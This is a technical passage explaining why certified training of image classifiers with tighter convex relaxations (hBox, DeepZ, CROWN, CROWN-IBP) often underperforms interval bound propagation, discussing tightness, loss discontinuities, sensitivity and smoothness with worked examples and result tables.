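For a fixed network, a tighter relaxation gives a lower certified loss that is closer to the true worst-case loss. This was expected to help training because a loose bound also penalizes weights that do no harm. In the earlier example of a two-class classifier, the true worst-case loss was 0.20, but the certified loss was 0.97 with IBP and 0.47 with CROWN. Training on the IBP loss would change the weights partly to remove an error that exists only in the bound. Training on the CROWN loss would do this less, which should leave the network freer to fit the data.

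Training and certifying with the tighter relaxation should give higher certified accuracy if two more assumptions hold. Gradient descent must minimise the tighter loss about as well as the looser one, and the relaxation that was tighter before training must still be tighter on the trained network.

An experiment by Jovanović and colleagues supports the expectation that tighter bounds help training when the looser and tighter versions are otherwise built in the same way. They loosened IBP by replacing the interval [l, u] before every ReLU with [l − ω, u + ω]. A larger ω gives provably looser bounds, and the bounds still change continuously with the weights. On the MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.3, average certified accuracy over four seeds fell from 85.4 percent at ω = 0.01 to 80.0 percent at ω = 1 and 73.4 percent at ω = 2. At ω = 5 it was 13.4 percent, close to the 11.3 percent of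 a run that has failed completely.

### The best attainable certified accuracy

For relaxations with a proven order, Jovanović and colleagues turn the argument into a short theorem. Fix an architecture, a set of inputs and a radius, and let C(θ, r) be the share of inputs that relaxation r certifies when the network has weights θ. If r₁ is provably tighter than r₂, then

max C(θ, r₁) ≥ max C(θ, r₂),

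where each maximum runs over all possible weights θ.

To prove it, let θ₁ be the best weights for r₁ and θ₂ the best weights for r₂. (Such weights exist, because a finite set of inputs allows only finitely many values of C.) Then

C(θ₂, r₂) ≤ C(θ₂, r₁) ≤ C(θ₁, r₁).

The first step holds because r₁ certifies everything r₂ certifies on the same network, and the second holds because θ₁ is the best choice for r₁.

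Training with hBox fell at least 17 percentage points short of this maximum on the MNIST dense network at ε = 0.3. With the weights it found, hBox certifies only 57.0 percent of the test images. Interval training of the same architecture found weights with which both IBP and hBox certify 74.0 percent. A lower maximum for hBox therefore can't explain why hBox training did worse than interval training in this comparison.

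Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimizer, only tightness would matter in choosing between two relaxations when one is provably tighter than the other. This holds only if the optimizer maximizes certified accuracy itself. Training minimizes the average certified loss on the training images, which can fall even when fewer images are certified. Suppose the upper bounds on the logit difference for two images are both −0.1. Both images are certified, and the average loss is 0.64. If the bounds change to −3 and +0.1, the average loss drops to 0.40, but only one image is still certified. Even a perfect minimizer of the hBox loss might therefore reach lower certified accuracy than interval training.

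The theorem also does not cover most of the paradox, because neither DeepZ nor CROWN is provably tighter than IBP. Taking the tighter of the IBP and CROWN bounds would give a new relaxation that is never looser than either, but the theorem would still give no guarantee for CROWN alone.

Finally, the theorem assumes that training and certification use the same relaxation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a newer group of methods that certify with branch and bound after training. Given enough time, such a verifier gives the same result for a given network whichever relaxation was used in training, so the training relaxation matters only through its effect on the weights.

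### Certifying one network with five relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues certified each of their trained MNIST networks with all five relaxations, so their results directly test the assumption that the ranking still holds after training. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at ε = 0.3, again with the DeepZ and CROWN headings corrected.

| Network | Trained with | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
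|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | IBP | 74.0 | 74.0 | 64.5 | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Dense | hBox | 57.0 | 57.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Dense | CROWN-IBP (R) | 1.8 | 10.4 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 56.8 |
| Dense | DeepZ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Dense | CROWN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| Convolutional | IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 46.7 |
| Convolutional | hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 |
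| Convolutional | CROWN-IBP (R) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Convolutional | DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 74.0 |
| Convolutional | CROWN | 0.0 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

On the interval-trained dense network, IBP certifies 74.0 percent of the images, CROWN 25.5 percent and DeepZ 3.7 percent, so IBP ranks first instead of last. The usual order returns on the CROWN-trained dense network, where IBP certifies no images. In the two hBox rows, IBP certifies as many images as hBox does. hBox training seems to have produced networks on which the exact linear relations no longer help.

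The order can also reverse. For example, let a and b again range over [−1, 1], and let the output be ReLU(a + ½) + ReLU(b + ½). Each ReLU has an input between −½ and 3/2, so IBP gives [0, 3/2] for each unit and [0, 3] for the sum, which is the exact range. DeepZ's lower line has slope 3/4 and falls to −3/8 for each unit, so DeepZ gives [−0.75, 3]. CROWN uses slope 1 for its lower line because u is larger than |l|, which gives [−1, 3].

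Backsubstitution helped in the earlier example because the input b cancelled. Here the two units depend on different inputs, so nothing cancels. The sloping lower lines still reduce precision, with no gain to offset the loss. Which relaxation is tighter therefore depends on the weights, and these change during training.

Each certified loss also favours only weights that make its own bounds small. Interval training penalises weights that make intervals very wide, but CROWN training does not if their contributions cancel during backsubstitution. If interval training removes most of the dependencies between neurons, backsubstitution has little left to cancel in the trained network.

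The reversal is weaker at small radii. On the interval-trained convolutional network at ε = 0.1, IBP certifies 94.6 percent of the images, CROWN 92.9 percent and DeepZ 92.3 percent. Jovanović and colleagues write that almost all interval-trained networks do extremely badly under DeepZ, but this is true of only two of the four in their table, the ones at ε = 0.3. The opposite mismatch is more consistent, with IBP certifying at most 12.0 percent of the images on any of the four DeepZ-trained networks at either radius.

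### Which functions allow exact bounds

All these figures come from networks that gradient descent found. To learn whether the best achievable certified robustness is higher with tighter relaxations, we need to know which networks exist, whether or not gradient descent finds them.

In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved a universal approximation theorem for IBP. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a finite ReLU network for which, on every input box, IBP's lower and upper bounds are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum over that box.

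Suppose a classification problem has two classes, and the boxes around test inputs of different classes never overlap. Then some continuous function equals −1 on every box of one class and +1 on every box of the other. By the theorem with δ = ½, there is a network whose IBP upper bound is at most −½ on the first class's boxes and whose IBP lower bound is at least ½ on the second's, so IBP certifies every test input. With no limit on network size, IBP can therefore reach 100 percent certified accuracy, and no tighter relaxation can exceed that.

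The theorem doesn't settle what happens in a fixed small architecture, such as the dense MNIST network, where the best achievable certified robustness could still differ between two relaxations. It also doesn't guarantee that training finds the right weights.

Baader and colleagues look for such differences by requiring exact bounds. They call a relaxation precise on a network if its output bounds equal the true range for every input box. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, and ask for a given function whether the relaxation is precise on some finite ReLU network that computes it.

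The absolute value |x| is a simple function that IBP cannot bound exactly but a tighter relaxation can. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has the exact range [0, 1] on the interval [−1, 1], but IBP gives [0, 2]. Matthew Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that no other ReLU network for |x| makes IBP precise either. DeepPoly-0 uses the upper bounds (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). The x cancels when these are added, so the sum is at most 1 and the bounds are exact.

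| Relaxation | Inputs | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | one | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | one | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | one | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | one | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle | several | no | no | no |

The table shows for which classes of functions Baader and colleagues could, as of 2023, always find a network with exact bounds. A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several ReLUs in a layer jointly, so it is tighter than the triangle relaxation but takes a lot of computation. The CROWN results are for versions that always use the same lower slope, whereas CROWN as used in training switches between two slopes.

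IBP does well on monotone functions of one input because such a function is a sum of ramps. For an increasing function, each ramp rises from 0 to some height β between two points x₀ and x₁ and is flat elsewhere:

β − ReLU(β − β/(x₁ − x₀) · ReLU(x − x₀)).

The inner ReLU flattens the ramp at the bottom, and the outer one flattens it at the top. IBP is exact for each ramp. All the ramps reach their highest values at the same end of the input interval, so adding their intervals loses no precision.

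Tighter relaxations are also precise on more of the networks that compute a given function. For example, one network computes |x| as −x + 2·ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], IBP bounds its output by [−1, 3] and DeepPoly-0 by [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives exactly [0, 1] because it keeps both −x and x as lower bounds, and the larger of the two is never below zero. Baader and colleagues prove that for convex functions of one input, the triangle relaxation is precise on exponentially more of these networks than DeepPoly-0. They conjecture that more good networks would therefore be available when training with tighter relaxations, if the optimization problems could be solved.

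This advantage may not carry over to images, which have hundreds of inputs. The triangle relaxation cannot be precise even for max(x, y), which has only two. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the exact range is [0, 1], but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and IBP gives 2. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation is not precise on any finite ReLU network for this function, so neither is any other relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. IBP can still come arbitrarily close to the exact range on a large enough network, by the 2020 theorem.

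Tighter relaxations therefore have a clear advantage in exact expressivity only for functions of one input. In 2023, Baader and colleagues still considered it an open question whether better optimization would let tighter relaxations produce better image classifiers. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* has since reported higher certified accuracy with DeepPoly than with IBP after smoothing the training loss, which suggests that optimization is at least part of the difficulty.

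## Continuity of the training loss

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and works well only if the slope at the current weights predicts how each step will change the loss. *Certified Defenses* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, points out that this prediction can fail for three of the four tighter relaxations. With hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R), a tiny change in a weight can make the certified loss jump.

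For a fixed input box, a relaxation's bounds on each logit are functions of the network's weights. The relaxation is continuous if these functions are continuous for every network and every box. The certified loss is a continuous function of the bounds, so it can jump only where the bounds do.

The relaxation causes the jumps. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its weights, and so do its highest and lowest outputs over a box, which makes the true worst-case loss continuous as well.

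### An example with one adjustable weight

Jovanović and colleagues show the jumps on a very small network. Its input x ranges over [−1, 1], and two identical hidden units compute h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + w), where w is the only adjustable weight. The two outputs are

y₁ = h₂ + 1 and y₂ = h₂ − h₁.

The second output is always zero because the hidden units are equal. Both units have input bounds l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, so they are unstable when w lies between −1 and 1.

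CROWN's lower bound on y₁ jumps at w = 0. When w ≤ 0, |l| ≥ u, so CROWN uses the lower line 0 for the hidden unit and gives the exact bound y₁ ≥ 1. When w > 0, u > |l|, so CROWN switches to the lower line x + w. The minimum of x + w over the box is w − 1, so the bound becomes y₁ ≥ w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, although the true minimum of y₁ stays at 1. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same jump because it also uses CROWN's lines for its final bounds.

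The hBox lower bound on y₂ jumps at w = 1, where the hidden units become stable. Below w = 1, hBox bounds each unit between the constants 0 and w + 1, which gives y₂ ≥ −(w + 1), and this bound approaches −2 as w approaches 1. From w = 1, hBox uses the exact relation h = x + w for both units, so the two terms cancel and the bound is 0. IBP gives the same bound as hBox below w = 1, but it never uses the exact relation, so its bound stays at −2 from w = 1.

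The table gives the lower bounds on either side of each jump.

| Relaxation | y₁ at w = 0 | y₁ at w = 0.01 | y₂ at w = 0.99 | y₂ at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBP | 1 | 1 | −1.99 | −2 |
| hBox | 1 | 1 | −1.99 | 0 |
| DeepZ | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0 |
| CROWN | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

While the units are unstable, DeepZ's lower bounds are (w² + 1)/2 for y₁ and (w² − 1)/2 for y₂. The bound on y₁ is looser than IBP's, but neither bound jumps.

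In a blog post, Jovanović illustrates the discontinuity in CROWN's bounds with a single neuron whose input bounds start at l = −5 and u = 8. If u falls below 5, CROWN's lower line switches from v to 0, and the lower bound on the neuron's output jumps from −5 to 0.

A switch does not always change the output bounds. In the small network, CROWN's lower bound on y₂ is −1 at w = 0 with either line. But a large network has many ReLUs, and each can cause a jump, at |l| = u with CROWN or at l = 0 with hBox.

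### Why the bounds of IBP and DeepZ never jump

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the output bounds of IBP and DeepZ are continuous in the weights of any ReLU network. For IBP, this follows because it computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's bounds and the weights, using only sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs. These operations are all continuous, and so is any combination of them.

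Backsubstitution in DeepZ involves choices, so proving continuity requires checking that the bounds agree wherever a choice changes. One choice is whether to use a neuron's upper or lower line, which depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The sign changes only where the coefficient is zero, and there the term is zero with either line.

The relaxation also depends on whether a ReLU is stable. An unstable ReLU is bounded below by the line λv and above by λ(v − l), with λ = u/(u − l). As l rises to 0, λ approaches 1 and both lines approach v, the exact output of an active ReLU. As u falls to 0, λ approaches 0 and both lines approach 0, the exact output of an inactive ReLU. Between these points, the bounds are continuous because they use only elementary operations and the denominator u − l is never zero for an unstable ReLU.

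CROWN also agrees with the exact relation at l = 0 and u = 0, but its extra choice of lower line causes a jump in between. hBox is continuous at u = 0 but jumps at l = 0, where its bounds change from the constants 0 and u to the exact relation v. Both jumps are side effects of rules that make the relaxation tighter for some weights.

### How a jump misleads gradient descent

A gradient gives the slope on one side of a jump and no information about the other side. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* illustrates this with the CROWN bound on y₁, treated as a loss to minimise. For w above zero, the bound equals w, so its slope is 1. Starting at w = 0.25 with steps of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 0.15, then 0.05, then −0.05. The loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and then jumps to 1. The slope at −0.05 is zero, so w stays there.

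Certified training would normally raise the lower bound on the correct logit, not reduce it. The hBox bound on y₂ shows that a jump can also do harm when training raises the bound. Suppose that y₂ is the correct logit and w = 1.05, so the bound is 0. The loss on other images then pushes w down to 0.95, and the bound drops to −1.95. The bound now equals −(w + 1), which rises as w falls, so gradient descent moves w even further from 1.05. w stops at −1, where the bound is 0 again but both hidden units are off for the whole box.

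In this example, the hBox bound is the IBP bound plus a step of height 2 at w = 1. The two bounds have the same slope everywhere else, so the extra precision of hBox doesn't help gradient descent choose w. It can do harm if the output weights change too. If y₂ = c(h₂ − h₁) with c positive, IBP gives a lower bound of −2c for w above 1, so interval training reduces c. The hBox bound there is 0 for any c, so nothing in the loss keeps c small. If w later falls below 1, the bound drops by 2c.

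An appendix to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* describes more generally how gradients miss jumps in a loss. If a loss is the sum of a continuous function and a step function, its gradient is almost everywhere that of the continuous part, because the step function is flat between jumps. A method that uses only gradients therefore ends up where it would without the steps. This does no harm if the continuous part and the full loss have their minima in roughly the same place. But with two or more weights, some losses can't be split this way, because the height of a jump can vary along its edge. For these losses, where training ends depends heavily on the starting point and the path.

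Jovanović and colleagues also plotted a case in which gradient descent crosses a jump in the bound and does not recover. They used networks with a single input, two hidden layers of ten neurons and two outputs, and drew the input, weights and biases at random from the integers between −4 and 4. They adjusted the first-layer weights along one direction to raise the lower bound on one output. The best CROWN bound along this line was higher than the best IBP bound. But during gradient descent on the CROWN bound, the bound dropped at a jump and settled at a lower value than gradient descent reached with IBP.

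The plotted network was chosen from several sampled networks because it showed the effect best. The plot therefore shows that jumps in the loss can make CROWN do worse than IBP, but not that this is common.

### Counting jumps in real networks

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether jumps occur in practice. They trained their dense MNIST network normally, then shifted its first-layer weights in the gradient direction of one output and plotted the lower bound on that output for one image at ε = 0.15. The bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) jumped, but those from IBP and DeepZ did not. CROWN had more jumps than CROWN-IBP (R) because it also uses the switching rule to compute its hidden-layer bounds.

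*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* reports a similar result for the loss itself, on a small convolutional network trained with PGD. The CROWN-IBP (R) and CROWN losses had jumps along the CROWN gradient, while the IBP loss was continuous.

Jovanović and colleagues also counted jumps while they trained the dense MNIST network with each relaxation. Every 50 steps, they took a batch of 100 images and searched for jumps separately for each image, as follows:

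1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights.
2. Draw a line segment through the current weights that extends 0.03 times the gradient in both directions.
3. Compute the loss at 500 evenly spaced points on the segment, and the absolute difference Δᵢ between each point and the next.
4. Record a jump if some Δᵢ is larger than both 10·Δᵢ₋₁ + 0.00001 and 10·Δᵢ₊₁ + 0.00001.

Comparing each difference with its neighbours distinguishes jumps from steep slopes, since a steep slope would make the neighbouring differences large too. The result is the share of the 100 images with at least one jump. CROWN had more jumps than CROWN-IBP (R), both during training and on the normally trained network.

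This measure shows how often jumps occur near the training path, but not how much harm they do. An image with one tiny jump counts as much as an image with many large ones. The segment searched is also longer for relaxations with larger gradients, which could explain some of the differences between relaxations.

Jovanović and colleagues repeated the plots for the finished dense MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, again on a single image. The plots for CROWN and hBox had far fewer jumps when the network had been trained with the same relaxation than when it had been trained normally or with another one. The networks trained with CROWN or hBox still had low certified accuracy, which Jovanović and colleagues take as a sign that the jumps were removed during training, but only after they had already harmed it.

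The plots can't confirm this interpretation. They show that few jumps remained for one image. A network could also have few jumps and poor certified accuracy for unrelated reasons. It is unclear how training would have removed the jumps, since gradients don't reflect them. They may have disappeared as a by-product of other changes, such as fewer unstable ReLUs. A direct test would compare training with and without the jumps, with everything else the same.

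### Testing the explanation on hBox and DeepZ

hBox comes closest to such a test among the existing relaxations. It is provably tighter than IBP, and it is no more sensitive, sensitivity being the other property that Jovanović and colleagues blame for poor training. Of the three properties they consider, only continuity counts against hBox. Yet hBox training gives lower certified accuracy than interval training in all six settings of their main comparison. This supports the claim that jumps are harmful.

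The effect of the learning rate also suggests that hBox has an optimization problem. On the MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.3, halving the learning rate brought hBox to within 0.7 points of IBP, while doubling it left hBox 16.7 points behind. IBP's result changed by only about one point. But on the dense network, a lower learning rate did not help hBox.

Jumps could also help explain why IBP's advantage is mostly limited to large radii. If the input of the small example ranges over [−ε, ε] instead of [−1, 1], the CROWN jump has height ε and the hBox jump has height 2ε, so both shrink as the radius does. The results only partly fit this explanation. On three of the four MNIST and FashionMNIST networks, hBox does worse relative to IBP at ε = 0.3 than at 0.1, and on one of them, the FashionMNIST dense network, it is 2.1 points ahead of IBP at 0.1. But on the FashionMNIST convolutional network,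 hBox trails IBP by 7.5 points at 0.1 and only 4.9 at 0.3.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing* later tested the effect of continuity with a training method that replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random changes to them. Averaging over all such changes would remove every jump in the loss, but in practice the method uses a limited sample. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified accuracy of hBox rose from 57.9 to 70.5 percent with smoothing, while that of IBP fell from 77.2 to 74.0 percent. This reduced IBP's lead from 19.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The smoothed runs also started from PGD-trained weights, so smoothing was not the only change.

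Continuity can't be the whole explanation, because DeepZ's loss is continuous and its certified accuracy is still lower than IBP's. On the MNIST convolutional network at ε = 0.3, DeepZ is much further below IBP than hBox is. CROWN-IBP (R) also has higher certified accuracy than DeepZ in all six settings of the main comparison, even though its loss is discontinuous and its bounds are usually looser.

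The comparison between DeepZ and CROWN fits the explanation better. CROWN is usually tighter, and Jovanović and colleagues derive the same sensitivity for both, but only CROWN makes the loss discontinuous. DeepZ's certified accuracy is 1.1 to 6.9 points higher in four of the five settings that CROWN could handle, and 0.4 points lower in the other. These are single runs, and in most settings the differences are small compared with the gap between either relaxation and IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute DeepZ's poor results to its sensitivity and suggest that CROWN-IBP (R) beats DeepZ because CROWN-IBP (R) has less sensitive bounds.

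## Sensitivity and smoothness of the training loss

A continuous loss can still be hard to minimise if its slope changes so quickly that gradient descent overshoots. Jovanović and colleagues describe this problem with an algebraic degree, which they call sensitivity. DeepZ is the best test of their idea because its loss is continuous but its sensitivity is high.

### How the degree grows with depth

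If we shift all the first-layer weights by δ along a gradient direction and keep the input box and all other weights fixed, every bound in the network depends only on δ. Each bound is a polynomial in δ or a ratio of two polynomials, and the formula changes where a ReLU becomes stable or a coefficient changes sign. The degree of a bound is the larger of the degrees of its numerator and denominator, where a plain polynomial has denominator 1. The sensitivity of a relaxation is the worst-case degree of its output bounds.

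For example, let a hidden unit compute ReLU((1 + δ)x + ½) for an input x in [−1, 1]. For small δ, its input bounds are l = −½ − δ and u = 3/2 + δ. IBP bounds the output by 0 and 3/2 + δ, which are both linear in δ. DeepZ gives the same upper bound, but its lower bound is

λl = −(3/2 + δ)(½ + δ)/(2 + 2δ).

The numerator has degree 2 because λ and l both depend on δ.

With IBP, the degree stays at 1 in a network of any depth. The first-layer bounds are linear in δ, and each later layer adds up the previous layer's bounds with fixed weights. A ReLU either leaves a bound unchanged or replaces it with 0. hBox also has degree 1, because it uses only the constants 0 and u for unstable ReLUs and exact linear relations elsewhere.

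With DeepZ, the degree grows at every layer. We assume each layer has M neurons and call its linear part, including the biases, an affine layer.

1. After the first affine layer, l and u have degree 1.
2. At the first ReLU layer, λ = u/(u − l) has degree 1, so λv has degree 2.
3. The next affine layer adds M of these fractions. Putting them over a common denominator can multiply the degree by M, which gives 2M.
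4. At the next ReLU layer, suppose that the bounds have degree N. The slope u/(u − l) now combines two fractions and can have degree 2N. Multiplying it by v gives 3N.
5. The affine layer after that raises the degree to 3MN.

Steps 4 and 5 form a block that multiplies the degree by 3M. With B such blocks, the sensitivity is 2·3^B·M^(B+1). CROWN has the same sensitivity because it uses the same upper line, and its lower lines, 0 and v, don't raise the degree.

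The dense MNIST network has five affine layers with four ReLU layers between them. The first ReLU layer belongs to steps 2 and 3, so B = 3. Jovanović and colleagues set M to 400, the width of the largest layer, which gives 2·3³·400⁴, or about 1.4 × 10¹².

CROWN-IBP (R) has lower sensitivity because it takes the hidden-layer bounds l and u from IBP. The slope λ therefore always has degree 1, and a ReLU raises the degree from N to N + 1 instead of 3N. Each block raises the degree from N to (N + 1)M, and the total is 2M^(B+1) + M^B + … + M, or about 5.1 × 10¹⁰ for the dense network.

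These formulas overcount because they treat all denominators as different. With CROWN-IBP (R), each denominator is u − l for one hidden neuron and is linear in δ. No term of the final bound contains the same neuron's denominator twice, so multiplying by all 800 of them removes every fraction and gives a degree of at most 801. With DeepZ and CROWN, all the bounds in a layer can share a denominator, which cancels in u/(u − l). A layer of M neurons then multiplies the degree by at most M + 1. With the actual layer widths of 400, 200, 100 and 100, the degree is at most about 8 × 10⁸.

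| Relaxation | Sensitivity formula | Dense network, M = 400 | With shared denominators and actual widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, hBox | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2M^(B+1) + M^B + … + M | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 801 |
| DeepZ, CROWN | 2·3^B·M^(B+1) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁸ |

The corrected figures still separate IBP and hBox from the other three methods. They also widen the gap between CROWN-IBP (R) and DeepZ, which is consistent with CROWN-IBP (R)'s higher certified accuracy.

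### Does a high degree make training harder?

Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for DeepZ, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) are upper bounds, while the result for IBP and hBox is exact. They consider only the first layer because the calculation would otherwise be intractable, but training changes all the layers. If the weights of all five affine layers change at once, IBP's bounds can have degree 5, since they multiply weights from every layer. The network's own output has the same degree, so IBP does not increase it.

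A more serious objection is that the degree does not measure the size of the coefficients. The polynomial δ + δ¹⁰¹ has degree 101, but it is almost a straight line for δ between −½ and ½, and it has no local optimum anywhere. A function made of straight pieces can have many local optima, and IBP's bounds bend wherever a weight changes sign or a ReLU changes state. Jovanović and colleagues agree that the coefficients matter, but leave them out because they depend on the weights, which makes a worst-case formula difficult to find.

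To argue that high degrees are harmful, they cite theoretical work on how hard it is to optimise polynomials and rational functions. One of these papers, by Panos Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis, proves that even some quadratic problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. Their result doesn't show that problems become harder as the degree rises further.

Another plot uses a small random network like the one in the example of a harmful jump, again chosen because it showed the effect best. The lower bound from DeepZ was higher than that from IBP at every δ. But when gradient descent was used to raise the bound, it stopped at a poor local maximum with DeepZ and reached a higher value with IBP.

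They tracked sensitivity during training on the dense MNIST network by counting B′, the number of blocks with at least one unstable ReLU. A block whose ReLUs are all stable acts as part of a single affine layer, so it doesn't raise the degree. They took the base-M logarithm of sensitivity to be B′ + 1 for CROWN-IBP (R) and about 1.18·(B′ + 1) for DeepZ and CROWN. DeepZ's sensitivity was high very early in training, and they attribute its poor results to this.

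This measure only inserts a count of unstable layers into the formula, so it doesn't show directly how the loss behaves. A layer with one unstable ReLU counts as much as a layer with 400. The measure also hardly separates DeepZ from CROWN-IBP (R), since their values differ by only 18 percent when the same number of blocks is unstable.

The formula also fails to predict when DeepZ does worse than IBP. The perturbation radius affects the degree only through the number of unstable layers. On the MNIST dense network, DeepZ beats IBP at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.3, although its degree is the same at all three radii unless whole layers are stable at the smaller ones. The convolutional network has only one block and about 3,000 neurons in its largest layer, so the formula gives it a degree below 10⁸, far less than for the dense network. Yet DeepZ trails IBP by more on the convolutional network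 at ε = 0.3. The two architectures differ in other ways too, but a useful measure of difficulty would have to include the coefficients.

### Smoothness between training steps

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown coefficients by comparing the loss and its gradient at successive training steps. They call a loss landscape smooth if the loss and its gradient change little over a step.

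Their first theorem relates smoothness to progress in a single step. On a parabola with slope s and curvature κ, the best possible step lowers the loss by s²/(2κ), so a gentler curve allows more progress. The theorem extends this idea to a network whose training radius is still growing. Let L be the loss at the target radius, and let θ and θ′ be the weights before and after the step. Then

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) · (1 − (μ/2) · cos²φ / ‖Hu‖).

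Here u is the direction of the gradient that determines the step, and ‖Hu‖ measures how quickly the gradient of L changes in that direction. φ is the angle between the gradients at the current and target radii. The positive number μ is at most ‖∇L‖²/(2L), so it can be large only where the loss is steep relative to its value. The theorem requires a step size within a certain interval and a loss that curves upwards along the step. In slides for a talk on the paper, Lee gives a simpler version for ordinary training, in which the change in the gradient divided by its length replaces ‖Hu‖.

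The second theorem relates the change in the gradient to the relaxation. Backsubstitution ends with a linear function g·x + b of the network's input, where g is a vector of coefficients. IBP passes on only constants, so g = 0. For other relaxations, g depends on the weights. Write g and g′ for the coefficients before and after the step, and take all derivatives with respect to the weights. For each training example, the change in the gradient of the loss is at most the largest value, over all classes, of

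2ε‖∇g‖ + C‖∇g′ − ∇g‖ + K‖θ′ − θ‖.

C bounds the size of the inputs, and K is a constant that depends on the relaxation and the class. The full theorem averages this expression over the training data. The first two terms disappear with IBP. Lee and colleagues conclude that training with other linear relaxations is less stable.

The first term may also explain why the radius matters, which sensitivity doesn't, because a larger ε magnifies the effect of coefficients that change quickly with the weights. However, the expression is only an upper limit on the change in the gradient, so a relaxation with a higher limit isn't necessarily less smooth. K could also be larger for IBP, where b alone makes up the whole bound.

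The theorem assumes that the gradient of b and the class probabilities computed from the bounds are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) violate such assumptions because their bounds jump. When the bounds jump, the probabilities do too, however small the change in the weights. The objection matters because CROWN-IBP (R) is one of the two tighter relaxations whose landscapes Lee and colleagues studied.

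Strictly, the condition on b fails even for IBP, because IBP's bounds contain absolute values of weights, and the slope of |w| jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0. Lee and colleagues call their assumptions natural for weights that are close together, such as those before and after one training step. The assumptions are reasonable for most steps, but not for a step that crosses a jump or a kink.

Their measurements don't depend on these assumptions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with IBP, CAP (which gives the same bounds as DeepZ) and CROWN-IBP (R). They used ordinary training for the first ten epochs, then raised the radius steadily to 8/255 by epoch 130. They recorded how much the loss varied along the gradient direction, and how much successive gradients differed in length and direction. The loss varied much more with CAP and CROWN-IBP (R) than with IBP. The gradients were least stable early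 in the increase in radius for CAP, and around the middle of it for CROWN-IBP (R).

The tighter relaxations, CAP and CROWN-IBP (R), began with losses of 0.85 and 1.20, lower than IBP's 1.64, but IBP ended with the highest certified accuracy. Lee and colleagues suggest that training with a tight relaxation finds weights suited to small perturbations and then can't move far enough to reach weights suited to large ones. The measurements fit this explanation, but they come from networks whose weights had already developed differently, so the effect of the relaxation can't be separated from that of the weights.

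### A relaxation that is both tight and smooth

Lee and colleagues tested their account more directly by changing the lower lines in CROWN-IBP (R). They kept IBP's hidden-layer bounds and CROWN's upper line, but randomly set the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line to 0 or 1, varying the probability. The more slopes they set to 0, the smoother the loss tended to be. Setting all of them to 0 gave a smooth loss but looser bounds and worse results, so smoothness alone was not enough.

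They then designed a method that picks the slopes for their effect on the certified loss:

1. Compute the hidden-layer bounds with IBP.
2. Give the lower line of each unstable ReLU a random slope between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the certified loss with respect to these slopes.
4. Move each slope by at least 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut it off at 0 or 1.
5. Compute the loss again with the new slopes, and use it to train the weights.

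Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the final bound is valid. Because the step is so large, nearly every slope ends at exactly 0 or 1. CROWN also uses one of these two values, but selects it based on the area at each neuron. Most slopes in the new method end at 0. A lower line enters an upper bound with a negative weight, and the neuron's input is then usually near its lower end, which is below zero, so raising the slope would loosen the bound.

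The next table gives certified accuracy in percent, calculated from the verified errors that Lee and colleagues report. They certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

| Dataset and network | ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 95.7 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 90.2 |
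| MNIST | 0.4 | 82.0 | 76.2 | – | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 2/255 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 4/255 | 37.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 6/255 | 31.2 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 33.1 |
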